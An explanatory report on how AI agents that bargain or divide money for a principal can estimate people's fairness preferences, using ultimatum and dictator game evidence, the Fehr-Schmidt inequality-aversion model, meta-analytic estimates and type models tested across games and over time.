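# How AI agents can infer people's fairness preferences in negotiation and allocation

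## The problem and the models it rests on

People who bargain or divide money with others often care how the shares compare as well as how much they get. A fairness preference is a willingness to give something up for a division one considers fair. Experimental economists have measured such preferences for more than forty years, mostly with simple games that participants play for real money. Their results now matter to people who build AI agents, because an agent that negotiates or allocates for somebody has to work with preferences that nobody has written down.

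Suppose two freelance designers, Ana and Ben, have finished a job together, and the client will pay them a $1,000 bonus if they agree today on how to split it. An AI agent is negotiating for Ana and has time to make only one proposal. If it offers Ben $100 and he accepts, Ana keeps $900. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Many people in Ben's place would refuse, even though it would cost them $100. The agent has never dealt with Ben before, so it doesn't know whether he would accept $300, or even $400.

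An agent that bargains or allocates on someone's behalf is a delegate, and the person it acts for is its principal. Here the principal is Ana, and Ben is the counterpart, the person the agent bargains with. The agent needs to predict which offers Ben will refuse, but it also needs to learn what Ana considers fair. She may not want every dollar Ben would concede. Perhaps she thinks half is right because they did equal work, and would be annoyed to learn that her agent had pressed him to accept less. A delegate could therefore predict refusals perfectly and still make offers that its principal would be ashamed of.

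Researchers on cooperation between AI systems came to this question because they were worried about conflict. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among very powerful AI systems and the people who use them. Most of the agenda concerns AI systems dealing with each other. When people are involved, though, whether bargaining succeeds depends on how they respond, and Clifton points out that people often depart from what game theory prescribes. They refuse unfair splits, and they settle on divisions other than those that standard bargaining theories pick out. The agenda therefore calls for experiments on how people behave towards artificial agents. It also lists private information, and the incentive to misrepresent it, among the standard explanations of why rational parties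 fight. The offers Ben would refuse are private information of this kind.

### Two games

The bonus problem is an ultimatum game with named players. In an ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other, the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest positive amount possible.

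Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. According to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), participants in earlier bargaining studies could usually talk freely face to face, so physical attraction, prior acquaintance and many other factors could influence the bargaining. Güth wanted the simplest strategic situation he could find. The sums were small, 4 or 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that in 21 games among newcomers, the average offer was 37 per cent of the sum and seven proposers offered half. A week later, when the participants had experience, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

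*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 ultimatum game offers from nine sets of results. About 71 per cent of the offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Larger stakes changed little, even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was equal to three months' income. Responders are less likely to accept smaller offers, and according to Güth and Kocher, almost nobody accepts an offer well below 20 per cent. A proposer who cares only about money therefore does best by offering between 40 and 50 per cent.

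A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a generous offer from fear of refusal or from a wish to be fair, and the game cannot separate the two motives. The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this work, put typical giving in the dictator game at around 20 per cent, while responders in the ultimatum game end up with roughly 40 per cent. Much of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game therefore probably comes from fear of refusal.

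An agent acting for a principal can use the responder's choice in the ultimatum game to learn about the counterpart, and the dictator's choice to learn about the principal. The dictator's choice is less reliable evidence. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, found that ultimatum results hold up fairly well across different stakes and nationalities, whereas giving in the dictator game changes with many details of the design. An agent that watched Ana share a windfall once, under one set of conditions, would therefore learn only a little about what she thinks is fair.

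### Inequality aversion and the acceptance threshold

The most widely used model of these choices is the one that Fehr and Schmidt proposed. Person i receives x_i, the other person receives x_j, and i's utility is

U_i = x_i − alpha · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − beta · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Alpha is the weight on being behind and beta is the weight on being ahead, so only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than alpha, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Someone with a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a person who has less. Someone with an alpha of 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to take $1.25 away from the person who is ahead.

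The model gives an exact figure for the smallest share a responder will accept. Call the share on offer s, a fraction of the whole sum, and let it be below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by (1 − s) − s, which is 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − alpha(1 − 2s). Refusing is worth zero, since both get nothing and nobody is behind. The responder accepts when

s − alpha(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ alpha / (1 + 2 · alpha)

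An alpha of one third gives a threshold of 20 per cent, and an alpha of 0.75 gives 30 per cent. The threshold stays below one half however large alpha is. A responder who gets more than half always accepts, because beta is below 1 and so the discomfort of being ahead is always smaller than the gain.

The agent does not know Ben's alpha, but if it knows how alpha varies among people, it can estimate the probability that he will accept a given offer. An offer of s succeeds with everyone whose alpha is at most s/(1 − 2s). Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution to fit earlier ultimatum experiments, which Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) restate in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*: 30 per cent of people have an alpha of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. (Later estimates average about 0.47 for alpha and 0.33 for beta.) For a $1,000 bonus, the lowest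 offers these four groups would accept are $0, $250, $333 and $444. If the agent offers $250, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and Ana can expect $450. Offering $333 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, for an expected $600. Offering $444 always succeeds and leaves her $556. On money alone, $333 is the best offer.

The best offer also depends on Ana's own beta. If it is 0.25, her expected utility is 525 from offering $333 and 528 from offering $444, so the more generous offer is slightly better. If it is 0.6, she prefers an even split to any other, regardless of what Ben would accept. An agent that models Ben correctly can still choose the wrong offer if it assumes Ana cares only about money.

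Because each penalty grows in proportion to the inequality, the model predicts that a dictator will almost always give either nothing or half, but real dictators often give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that some people's dislike of being ahead must be nonlinear. They also use the even split as the standard of fairness because laboratory participants arrive as equals and get their roles by chance. Ana and Ben may not see themselves as equals if one of them did most of the work.

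A low threshold in one setting also does not carry over to another. In a French experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, several responders competed for a single proposer's offer, and by the fifth round 71 per cent of them were willing to accept an offer of zero. The same model explains this even if the responders were not selfish. A responder who expects a rival to accept cannot prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, so she may as well accept whatever is offered. An agent that saw Ben accept a very low offer when he was competing with other responders, and concluded that his alpha was close to zero, could make him the same offer over the bonus, have it rejected and lose the whole $1,000.

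### From a choice to an estimate

Real people are not as exact as a threshold. They misread offers, hesitate, and choose differently on different days. The logit choice rule allows for this by making the better option more likely the larger its advantage:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−lambda · [U(accept) − U(refuse)]))

Lambda sets how reliable the person's choices are. At zero she picks either option with equal probability, and as lambda grows she gets closer to always choosing the better one. Noise alone does not explain the refusals. A purely selfish responder loses money by refusing any positive offer, so under this rule she refuses less than half the time, and less often as the offer grows. Güth and Kocher likewise argue that responders might refuse low offers more often than high ones because costlier mistakes are rarer, but that this does not explain why they refuse substantial unfair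 offers as often as they do.

With a choice rule in hand the agent can learn. It starts from a prior, the probability it gives each value of alpha before Ben does anything. After it sees a choice it moves to a posterior by Bayes' rule:

P(alpha | choice) ∝ P(choice | alpha) · P(alpha)

The agent multiplies the prior probability of each alpha by the chance that a person with that alpha would have made this choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, suppose the agent offers Ben $300 and he refuses. The agent uses Fehr and Schmidt's four types as its prior, measures utility in shares of the bonus and sets lambda at 10. The chance of a refusal is then about 5 per cent for an alpha of 0, 27 per cent for 0.5, 73 per cent for 1 and almost 100 per cent for 4. The posterior probabilities of the four types are 3, 19, 53 and 24 per cent. The refusal therefore raises the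 estimated chance that Ben has an alpha of 1 or more from 40 to 77 per cent. If the two designers win another bonus, the agent now puts the chance that Ben would accept $400 at 69 per cent, down from 85 before the refusal.

One refusal changed the agent's estimates considerably, but the size of the change depends largely on lambda, which is itself a guess. With a lower lambda, the agent would attribute more of the refusal to noise and learn less from it. If Ben knows that the agent is learning and he expects to meet it again, he also has a reason to misrepresent his preferences by refusing offers he would otherwise accept.

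### Other reasons to refuse, or to give

This assumes that Ben refuses because he dislikes having less than the other player. Charness and Rabin objected in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) that the games the model was based on could not show this, because refusing a low ultimatum offer both shrinks the gap between the players and punishes the person who made the offer. To separate these motives, they designed 29 small games, in which 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions.

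One rival motive is concern for total welfare and for whoever is worst off. Participants chose between 400 for each player and an outcome that gave the chooser 375 and the other player 750. A selfish person takes the 400, as does someone who is averse to inequality or who cares only about the lowest payoff, which would drop from 400 to 375. Only a person who puts weight on the total gives up 25 so that the other player gets 350 more. About half of the participants did so. When the chooser got 400 either way, 31 per cent of a group of 26 still chose 400 for the other player over 750, which is the strongest sign of inequality aversion in these data. Most of the Barcelona participants were studying economics or business, and Fehr and Charness cite later work in which non-economists gave equality more weight than economists did.

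Charness and Rabin admit that people who value everyone's payoff have no reason to destroy money, so this motive cannot explain why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game. It may describe Ana better than inequality aversion does but be useless for predicting Ben.

Reciprocity can explain refusals. A reciprocal person wants to be kind to people who treat her fairly, and to withhold kindness from people who don't, or punish them. To detect reciprocity, an experimenter keeps the final options the same and changes what the other player did beforehand. Charness and Rabin let participants choose between 200 for themselves with 800 for the other player, and nothing for either. When the other player had made no earlier move, none of the 36 participants chose nothing, though under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution 70 per cent should have. When the other player had first turned down 750 for each,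 12 per cent of 26 participants chose nothing, which gives only limited support to the idea that ultimatum refusals are punishments. The evidence that people withdraw kindness is much clearer. Among Barcelona participants, 48 per cent accepted 375 so that the other player could have 750 when there had been no earlier move, but only 7 per cent did when the other player had passed up 550 for each. Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* offers a related explanation, in which responders become angry at a proposer who doesn't show some minimum level of altruism.

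The remaining alternative explanation is that Ben is following a norm. He may follow a rule such as "split a windfall evenly" because it is customary, whether or not the gap itself bothers him. To test this, one can keep the payoffs and everyone's conduct the same and change only what counts as proper, for instance by telling him how other people usually divide such a sum. If his choice changes, a fixed alpha cannot explain the change. The evidence here is thinner. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which the people who scored better in a quiz became proposers, and even splits grew less common although the sum and the rules were unchanged. That result fits a norm about who has earned what, but it also fits inequality aversion measured from a starting point other than an even split.

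The agent's next step should depend on which of these motives explains Ben's refusal. Clifton notes that an agent with limited computing power cannot consider every possible hypothesis, so the true one may be missing from its list. The update on Ben's refusal had this problem. Its only hypotheses were four values of alpha, so the agent could interpret the refusal only as dislike of being behind, and would make a larger offer next time. If Ben refused because he thought the agent was trying to cheat him, a larger offer might help, but so might an explanation of why $300 was on the table. To tell these motives apart, the agent would need to see him choose between the same amounts when nobody has treated him badly.

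## Twenty years of estimates of inequality aversion

The agent in the bonus example needed a prior for Ben's alpha before it had seen him do anything, so it used the four types that Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have since estimated alpha and beta in dozens of experiments. Nunnari and Pozzi combined the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. An agent could take its prior from this meta-analysis instead, but it would first have to know what kind of choice each estimate came from, because alpha and beta affect different choices.

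### What refusals and gifts reveal

A responder who accepts a low offer ends up with less than the proposer, so her answer can be used to estimate alpha. The threshold formula puts her alpha above one third if she refuses 20 per cent, and at 2 or below if she accepts 40 per cent. A single answer gives only one bound, but her answers to a range of offers place alpha between two bounds. None of these answers can be used to estimate beta.

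Under the linear model, a dictator gives only if her beta is above 0.5, so her decision shows only whether beta is above or below 0.5. A menu of choices gives a more precise estimate. Suppose that in each choice she can either keep $10 and leave the other person nothing, or have both of them receive $x, where x varies from choice to choice. Keeping the money is worth 10 − 10 · beta to her and the equal split is worth x, so if she is indifferent at some x, her beta is 1 − x/10. For example, someone who switches at $7 has a beta of 0.3.

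Experimenters can also measure alpha by asking people to choose between fixed pairs of payoffs, some of which give the chooser less than the other player. This involves no bargaining, and so no anger at the other player. Nunnari and Pozzi call a task strategic if a participant's earnings also depend on what others do, as in the ultimatum game, and separate such tasks from individual choices such as dictator games and payoff menus.

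The options in a task limit the estimates of alpha and beta it can produce. A person with a negative alpha likes the other player to get more even when that player is already ahead. She and a selfish person would both accept every ultimatum offer, so an experimenter who sees only their responses would give both an alpha of zero. According to Nunnari and Pozzi, the ultimatum and dictator games that Blanco, Engelmann and Normann used could only produce alphas from 0 to 4.5 and betas from 0 to 1.

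### Pooling the estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi tried to include every paper that had estimated alpha or beta with Fehr and Schmidt's model or an extension of it. They searched three citation databases for papers that cite the model, got 1,916 results, and excluded those that reported ultimatum or dictator games without estimating the parameters. That left 40 articles from 1999 to 2022, with 145 estimates of alpha and 144 of beta. All the experiments paid participants money. Most used college students, and only four studies had samples representative of a country's population.

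Each estimate describes a group of people. Just over half are means or medians of estimates made person by person, and about a quarter treat all participants as one representative person. The rest come from mixture models, in which each participant belongs to one of a few types, and Nunnari and Pozzi replaced the types with their weighted average. In one set of results from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, about 41 per cent of participants had an alpha of −0.16, 47 per cent had −0.07 and 12 per cent had 0.44. The average is −0.04, so a proposer who knew only the average would expect no refusals, but by the threshold formula one participant in eight would refuse any offer below 23 per cent.

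The pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, those with small standard errors. For 78 estimates Nunnari and Pozzi had no standard error and had to approximate it. Weighting by precision alone would be right if every study measured the same quantity, but they used different tasks and different people. The preferred model therefore splits each estimate into parts. For estimate j from study i,

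alpha_ij = alpha_0 + u_i + v_ij + e_ij

Here alpha_0 is the overall mean, u_i is the distance between study i's true average and that mean, v_ij covers differences among estimates within the study, and e_ij is sampling error. The term u_i keeps a paper with many estimates, such as Alger and van Leeuwen's with 21 alphas, from dominating the result. A simpler model without u_i gives a mean of 0.300.

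In the Bayesian version of the full model, the mean alpha is 0.467, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and the mean beta is 0.331, with an interval from 0.266 to 0.396. A conventional version gives almost the same figures. Someone with these average values would pay about 49 cents to give the other person a dollar when she is ahead, and about 32 cents to take a dollar away from the other person when she is behind. Nunnari and Pozzi report 87 cents for taking a dollar away, but they divide alpha by 1 − alpha, while Fehr and Schmidt's utility function implies alpha/(1 + alpha).

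The means have stayed fairly stable as the collection has grown. The July 2022 version of *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) covered 26 articles and reported means of 0.426 for alpha and 0.290 for beta. The figures above come from the December 2022 version, which Nunnari's CV lists as a working paper invited for resubmission to the *Economic Journal*. In the July version, adults seemed to mind being behind less than college students did, but this difference had disappeared by December.

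The interval from 0.302 to 0.642 describes uncertainty about the mean, and it is much too narrow to use as a prior for Ben. Even study averages have a standard deviation of about 0.47 around the overall mean, so the average alpha in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.5 and 1.4. Sampling error accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in alpha, so running the same experiments with more participants would hardly help the agent. It mostly needs to know which experiments resemble its own situation.

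### How the estimates vary

About 40 per cent of the alphas (57 of 145) are zero or negative, and 36 of those are significantly below zero, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that alpha is never negative. Each alpha describes a group, so these figures do not mean that 40 per cent of people are indifferent to being behind or enjoy it. Some people do act as if their alpha is negative, however. About half of Charness and Rabin's participants gave up 25 so that the other player would get 350 more and end up ahead, which in this model requires an alpha below −0.07. An agent that only makes ultimatum offers can treat such people as selfish, because selfish people also accept any offer, but an agent that divides money for them needs to account for their willingness to give up some of their own share to increase the total.

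Alpha and beta also have a correlation indistinguishable from zero (0.04) across the 140 pairs of estimates. In 83 of those pairs beta is at least as large as alpha, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The correlation across people could differ from the one across studies, but Nunnari and Pozzi cite several experiments that found no clear relationship among their participants. If Ben refuses a low offer, the agent should raise its estimate of his alpha but not change its estimate of his beta, because his refusal is no reason to expect him to be generous when he is ahead.

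The kind of task makes the largest difference. Alpha averages about 0.83 in strategic games and 0.24 in individual choices, while beta averages 0.23 in strategic games and 0.37 in individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi think that alpha in a strategic game reflects reciprocity as well as dislike of inequality. Part of the gap in alpha may also arise because an ultimatum game cannot produce a negative alpha, while a payoff menu can. They suggest that beta is higher in individual choices because people feel worse about being ahead when they alone determine the outcome.

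An agent should therefore choose its prior to suit its task. If it is making Ben an offer he can refuse, it should use the higher alpha, whether refusals come from envy or anger. The average alpha across Fehr and Schmidt's four types is 0.85, well above the overall mean of 0.467 but almost exactly the figure for strategic games, as expected, since the types were fitted to ultimatum games. If the agent is dividing money among people who have no say, the lower alpha and higher beta are better starting points.

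Estimates also differ by region, with beta averaging about 0.48 in studies from Southern Europe (France, Italy, Spain and Turkey) and about 0.28 in studies from Northern Europe and the United States. Alpha seems to be lower in Southern Europe than in Northern Europe, but the evidence is weak. Only six of the 42 studies took place in Southern Europe (three of the 42 came from a single article), and Nunnari and Pozzi warn that studies from different countries also differ in other ways. If an agent changed its prior for an Italian counterpart on this basis, it would partly be adjusting for the tasks used in Italian studies.

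### Tests for publication bias

The averages would be too high if researchers had left small or unwelcome estimates unpublished. One sign of this is a link between the size of an estimate and its standard error. Imprecise studies produce widely scattered results, so if only the results on one side get published, the published imprecise estimates are skewed toward that side. Nunnari and Pozzi found such a link, with imprecise, strongly negative alphas and imprecise, large positive betas both missing from the literature.

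They then regressed the estimates on their standard errors to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This lowers alpha to 0.34 (interval 0.19 to 0.49) and raises beta to 0.40 (interval 0.33 to 0.48). They also looked for p-hacking, where researchers adjust an analysis until its result is statistically significant. The number of results jumps slightly just past the significance threshold, but few results lie near it. Most of the significant results have very small p-values, as expected when an effect is real.

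Nunnari and Pozzi conclude that there is no compelling evidence of bias. They argue that the missing estimates may never have existed, because many tasks cannot produce them and because some would imply bizarre preferences. A person with a beta above 1, for example, would burn her own money to be less far ahead. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people dislike inequality, but an agent also needs to know how much they dislike it, and the estimate of alpha is not robust. The corrected alpha falls to 0.19 when only the estimates with known standard errors are kept. A person with an alpha of 0.467 would reject offers below 24 per cent of the sum, but an alpha of 0.19 lowers that threshold to 14 per cent.

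### Why the average makes a bad offer

Even a perfectly measured average would be a poor basis for an offer. Fehr and Schmidt's four types make up 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent of people, and their acceptance thresholds are 0, 25, 33.3 and 44.4 per cent respectively. If people follow these thresholds exactly, only the four thresholds are worth offering, because an offer between two of them costs more than the lower one and persuades no one else to accept. As before, one third is the best offer for a proposer who cares only about money.

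If the agent knows only that the average alpha is 0.85, it calculates a threshold of 0.85/2.7, or 31.5 per cent, offers that share and expects to keep the rest. But no type has an alpha of 0.85. The offer is more than the two lower types require and slightly less than the next type will accept, so 40 per cent of responders refuse, and the agent earns an average of 0.41 of the sum instead of 0.60. If the agent offers the mean of the types' thresholds, 21.9 per cent, only the selfish type accepts and the agent earns an average of 0.23.

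| Offer | Accepted at first | Expected share kept | Accepted after a refusal of 30% | Expected share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.45 | 0% | 0 |
| 31.5% | 60% | 0.41 | 0% | 0 |
| 33.3% | 90% | 0.60 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 44.4% | 100% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.56 |

The right-hand columns apply if the responder has already rejected an offer of 30 per cent. That rejection rules out the types with alphas of 0 and 0.5. The remaining types, with alphas of 1 and 4, made up 30 and 10 per cent of the population, so their posterior probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent. An offer of one third now has only a 75 per cent chance of being accepted, and the best offer rises to 44.4 per cent. An agent that had stored only an average alpha could not make this calculation, because it would not know which alphas remained possible.

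If the responder had accepted 30 per cent, the best offer next time would have been 25 per cent. A selfish Ben who bluffs by refusing $300 now therefore raises the agent's next offer from $250 to $444. If the agent never suspects him, he gains more than the $300 he gave up after two more bonuses. Exact thresholds also make the agent overconfident. If a selfish Ben refused by mistake, the agent would give his true type a probability of zero, and no later choice could raise it. The logit rule avoids this by leaving some probability on every type.

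Predictions of giving based on the average beta are also misleading. Fehr and Schmidt assigned a beta of 0 to 30 per cent of people, 0.25 to another 30 per cent and 0.6 to the remaining 40 per cent, for an average of 0.315. A dictator with that beta would give nothing. But the 40 per cent with a beta of 0.6 would each give half, so the average gift would be 20 per cent of the sum, about what experimenters observe.

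### Objections to the calibration and the linear form

The agent's best offer depends heavily on the types Fehr and Schmidt chose and the share of responders they gave each one. If people with an alpha of 4 made up more than one sixth of responders, instead of one tenth, offering 44.4 per cent would be better than offering one third. If that tenth had an alpha of 2 instead of 4, everyone would accept 40 per cent, and the proposer would earn 0.60, the same as from offering one third. So it matters whether the ultimatum data support these types and shares over others.

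Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequality aversion as a case study in why experimental economists should be more rigorous. According to Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, the complaint was that their 1999 paper claimed to have found the only distribution that fits the ultimatum data, and then claimed that it explained four other games. Fehr and Schmidt reply that they never claimed the distribution was unique. They chose a simple one that was consistent with the evidence, and they had called their own check against the other games "rather crude". In a rejoinder, *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked maintain that the data do not support the claims made for the theory, and that neither published reply disputed their facts.

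In the other reply, *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) call the critique deeply flawed. In the published version, Eckel and Gintis (2010) point to a considerable body of experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. But evidence that people dislike inequality does not establish how many of them have an alpha of 4. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the ultimatum data do not identify the distribution of alpha, and this limitation is what an agent most needs to know. Other distributions also fit the data, and under some of them a different offer is best. An agent could try several distributions and prefer an offer that does reasonably well under all of them. In the three versions considered here, an offer of 44.4 per cent never earns less than 0.556, while an offer of one third earns less than that once the most averse group exceeds one sixth of responders.

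Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour by social norms. They think people bring various norms into the laboratory, and the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt object that, without a theory of which norm applies when, norms can explain any result after the fact. Their own model could be proved wrong, because it predicts that nobody offers more than half in an ultimatum game and that when several proposers compete for one responder, the responder gets everything. Roth and colleagues observed relatively equal splits in the ultimatum game and nearly total concessions in the competitive game in four countries. This is a good argument for the model as a general theory, but it has less force for an agent that works in one setting and could find out how people there usually divide things.

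The linear form also cannot account for dictators who give something between nothing and half. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest added squared terms to both penalties to allow for curvature. If the penalty for being ahead is 0.2 times the gap plus 0.25 times its square, with all amounts measured as shares of the sum, a dictator does best by giving 20 per cent. The linear form is less of a problem for predicting refusals if the agent always bargains over the same sum, because a responder with a curved penalty still has a threshold below which they refuse, and the agent can learn it directly. If the sum changes, the linear model implies that the threshold stays at the same percentage, whereas in a model with squared dollar gaps the percentage can change.

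Fehr and Schmidt accept that their model does not fully describe how people care about others, but defend it as simple enough to use inside larger theories, where a more complete model might be intractable. An agent can compute its best offer numerically, so it does not need equations that a theorist can solve by hand. But after two or three choices by Ben, it has so little data that it can barely estimate one alpha, let alone a second parameter for curvature and others for reciprocity.

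## Whether one person's choices carry over to other games and later dates

So far the agent has watched Ben decide whether to accept a split and has predicted more decisions of the same kind. If his refusal points to a high alpha, the agent might also use that alpha to predict what he will offer as proposer, or whether he will do his half of the next job once Ana has done hers. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, alpha and beta belong to the person and not to the game, so estimates from one game can be used to predict choices in another. Fehr and Charness credit models of this kind with explaining why the same people act selfishly in some experiments and generously in others. To test whether an individual's alpha and beta carry over, an experimenter has to have the same people play several games, and preferably bring them back later.

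### The same people in four games

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) recruited 72 non-economists at Royal Holloway, near London. Each person played four two-player games and learned nothing about anyone else's choices until the end, when the experimenters picked one game at random and paid participants according to its outcome.

Participants marked every whole-pound offer they would accept in an ultimatum game over £20, and the lowest one gave their alpha. Their beta came from the point where they switched in a menu of dictator choices like the earlier one, but with £20 at stake instead of $10. The analysis covers 61 people, after excluding 11 who had no clear switching point in at least one of the two tasks.

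The remaining decisions were tests. One was the participant's own offer as a proposer. Another was a prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved in turn. Each got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got £17 and the other got £7. Every participant chose both as first mover and as second mover. In the last game, each player had £10 and could put any part of it into a common pot, which paid each player 70 pence for every pound in it.

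Some of the model's predictions don't depend on what a person expects others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a second mover whose partner has cooperated gets 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10 · beta from defecting, so the model predicts that she will defect if her beta is below 0.3. It also predicts that she will put nothing in the pot if her beta is that low, and that she will offer half in the ultimatum game if her beta is above 0.5. The first move in the prisoner's dilemma does depend on expectations. If people know how common high betas are, the model predicts that first movers with an alpha below 0.52 will cooperate.

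| Decision | Who should make it | How many should | How many did | People in both groups | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half | beta above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
| Put nothing in the pot | beta below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Cooperate as first mover | alpha below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect after cooperation | beta below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 | 12 |

In the first three rows, the group totals are close enough that the differences could be due to chance. The model predicts that 20 people would put nothing in the pot, and 17 did. But only seven of those 17 were among the 20, about as many as random selection would give, so the model was useful for estimating how many people would free ride but not for identifying them.

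In the last row, nearly twice as many people defected as the model allows. But here beta does help predict which individuals defected. Of the 20 people with a low beta, 16 defected, compared with 22 of the other 41.

Blanco and colleagues explain the mismatch by supposing that people act on different motives in different games. Alpha and beta can stand in for resentment in one game and for a wish to return favours in another, and so match the proportions of choices in both. But if the people who resent low offers are not the same people who return favours, a parameter measured in one game won't predict what each person does in the next. Consistent with this, the lowest offer a person would accept was almost uncorrelated with her contribution to the pot (0.07) and with her first move in the prisoner's dilemma (−0.03).

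Random error can't fully explain the weak correlations, even though each parameter rests on a single switching point and noisy measurements weaken every correlation. The same acceptance thresholds still had a correlation of 0.40 with the offers people made as proposers, perhaps because people who would refuse a low offer expect others to refuse it too. Cooperation as second mover had correlations of between 0.41 and 0.49 with offers, contributions and first moves. People therefore behaved consistently, but in ways that alpha and beta don't capture. Nine of the 61 offered half, cooperated in both roles and put at least half their money in the pot, while eleven did none of these things. Blanco and colleagues suspect that some people follow, and others ignore, a norm of cooperating and expecting the same from others.

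For the agent, the 0.40 is useful. If Ben ever makes an offer himself, his offer is some evidence about what he would refuse.

### Types, reciprocity and a second session

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, collected far more data on each person. Students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two allocations in February 2010, and 174 of them repeated the task in May. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 whose choices were too inconsistent to estimate their preferences and analysed the other 160.

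Their model adds reciprocity to Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters. In this report's notation, a person's utility is

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · other's payoff

The weight w is −alpha when the participant is behind and beta when she is ahead. If the other player has been kind to her, she adds gamma to w, and if he has been unkind, she adds delta, which is negative for someone who punishes. To estimate gamma and delta, the experimenters followed Charness and Rabin in presenting the same pairs of allocations with and without an earlier move by the other player. In one pair, the participant could take 1,050 points and leave the other player 270, or take 690 and leave him 390. In the version with a kind move, the other player had first passed up an allocation that gave her 550 and himself 530.

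The agent lacked this kind of comparison when it had to interpret Ben's refusal.

In the mixture model, the choices determine what the types are like. Bruhin and colleagues tried two, three and four types, and three gave the cleanest assignment of people to types and the most stable estimates.

| Type | Share in February | Share in May | alpha | beta | gamma | delta | Kept their type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
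| Strongly altruistic | 41% | 36% | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 74% |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 54% | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 84% |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | 10% | 0.44 | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 47% |

The parameters are the February estimates, and for the third type only alpha is clearly different from zero. When ahead, a strong altruist would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar, and $1.59 if he had been kind to her first. A moderate altruist would pay 15 cents either way. People of the third type would pay about 30 cents to take a dollar from someone who is ahead of them. (Bruhin and colleagues give 78 cents, but their own utility function implies the lower figure.)

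Three months later, 121 of the 160 people, or 76 per cent, were still in the same type. If the two assignments had been unrelated, about 41 per cent would have matched. The exception was the third type, where only nine of 19 people stayed and eight became moderate altruists. This is a problem for a negotiating agent, because these people are the most likely to reject its offers. The average estimate of gamma, which measures positive reciprocity, was also unstable, falling from 0.07 to 0.03 between the sessions, while the estimates of alpha, beta and delta hardly changed.

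### Predictions for new games

In May the students also played ten trust games. The other player could settle for 600 points each or trust the participant with the decision. If he trusted her, she could keep 1,200 and leave him nothing, or give up an amount c so that he got 900, with c ranging from 0 to 900. Personality, cognitive ability and background explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in these choices. Adding predictions based on each participant's type raised the figure to 34.9 per cent. Predictions based on individual estimates did no better, at 34.3 per cent, although they used 640 parameters and the types used only 12. In two further games, where participants could reward or punish the other player for an earlier choice, the corresponding figures were 3.5, 26.7 and 25.1 per cent.

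The jump from 5.9 to 34.9 per cent overstates the value of knowing someone's type. A person's personality and background are the same in all ten trust games, so they cannot explain why people repay trust less often as it gets more expensive. The type predictions take that cost into account. A fairer comparison would be with a model that includes the cost but treats everybody as the same average person. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) made that comparison in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, using a different clustering method. Three types predicted new behaviour substantially better than one average person did. They also predicted it as well as a model that gives each person their own preferences, which supports the Zurich result, and they were again stable over time.

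But the types differed from those in Zurich. Fehr and colleagues found an inequality-averse, an altruistic and a predominantly selfish type in all four of their data sets, whereas the Zurich students included no separate group that was selfish or that disliked inequality in both directions. This may be because the Zurich participants were students. *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) found an inequality-averse type in the general population but not among students. An agent could reasonably expect a few types to be enough, but it should not assume it already knows which ones.

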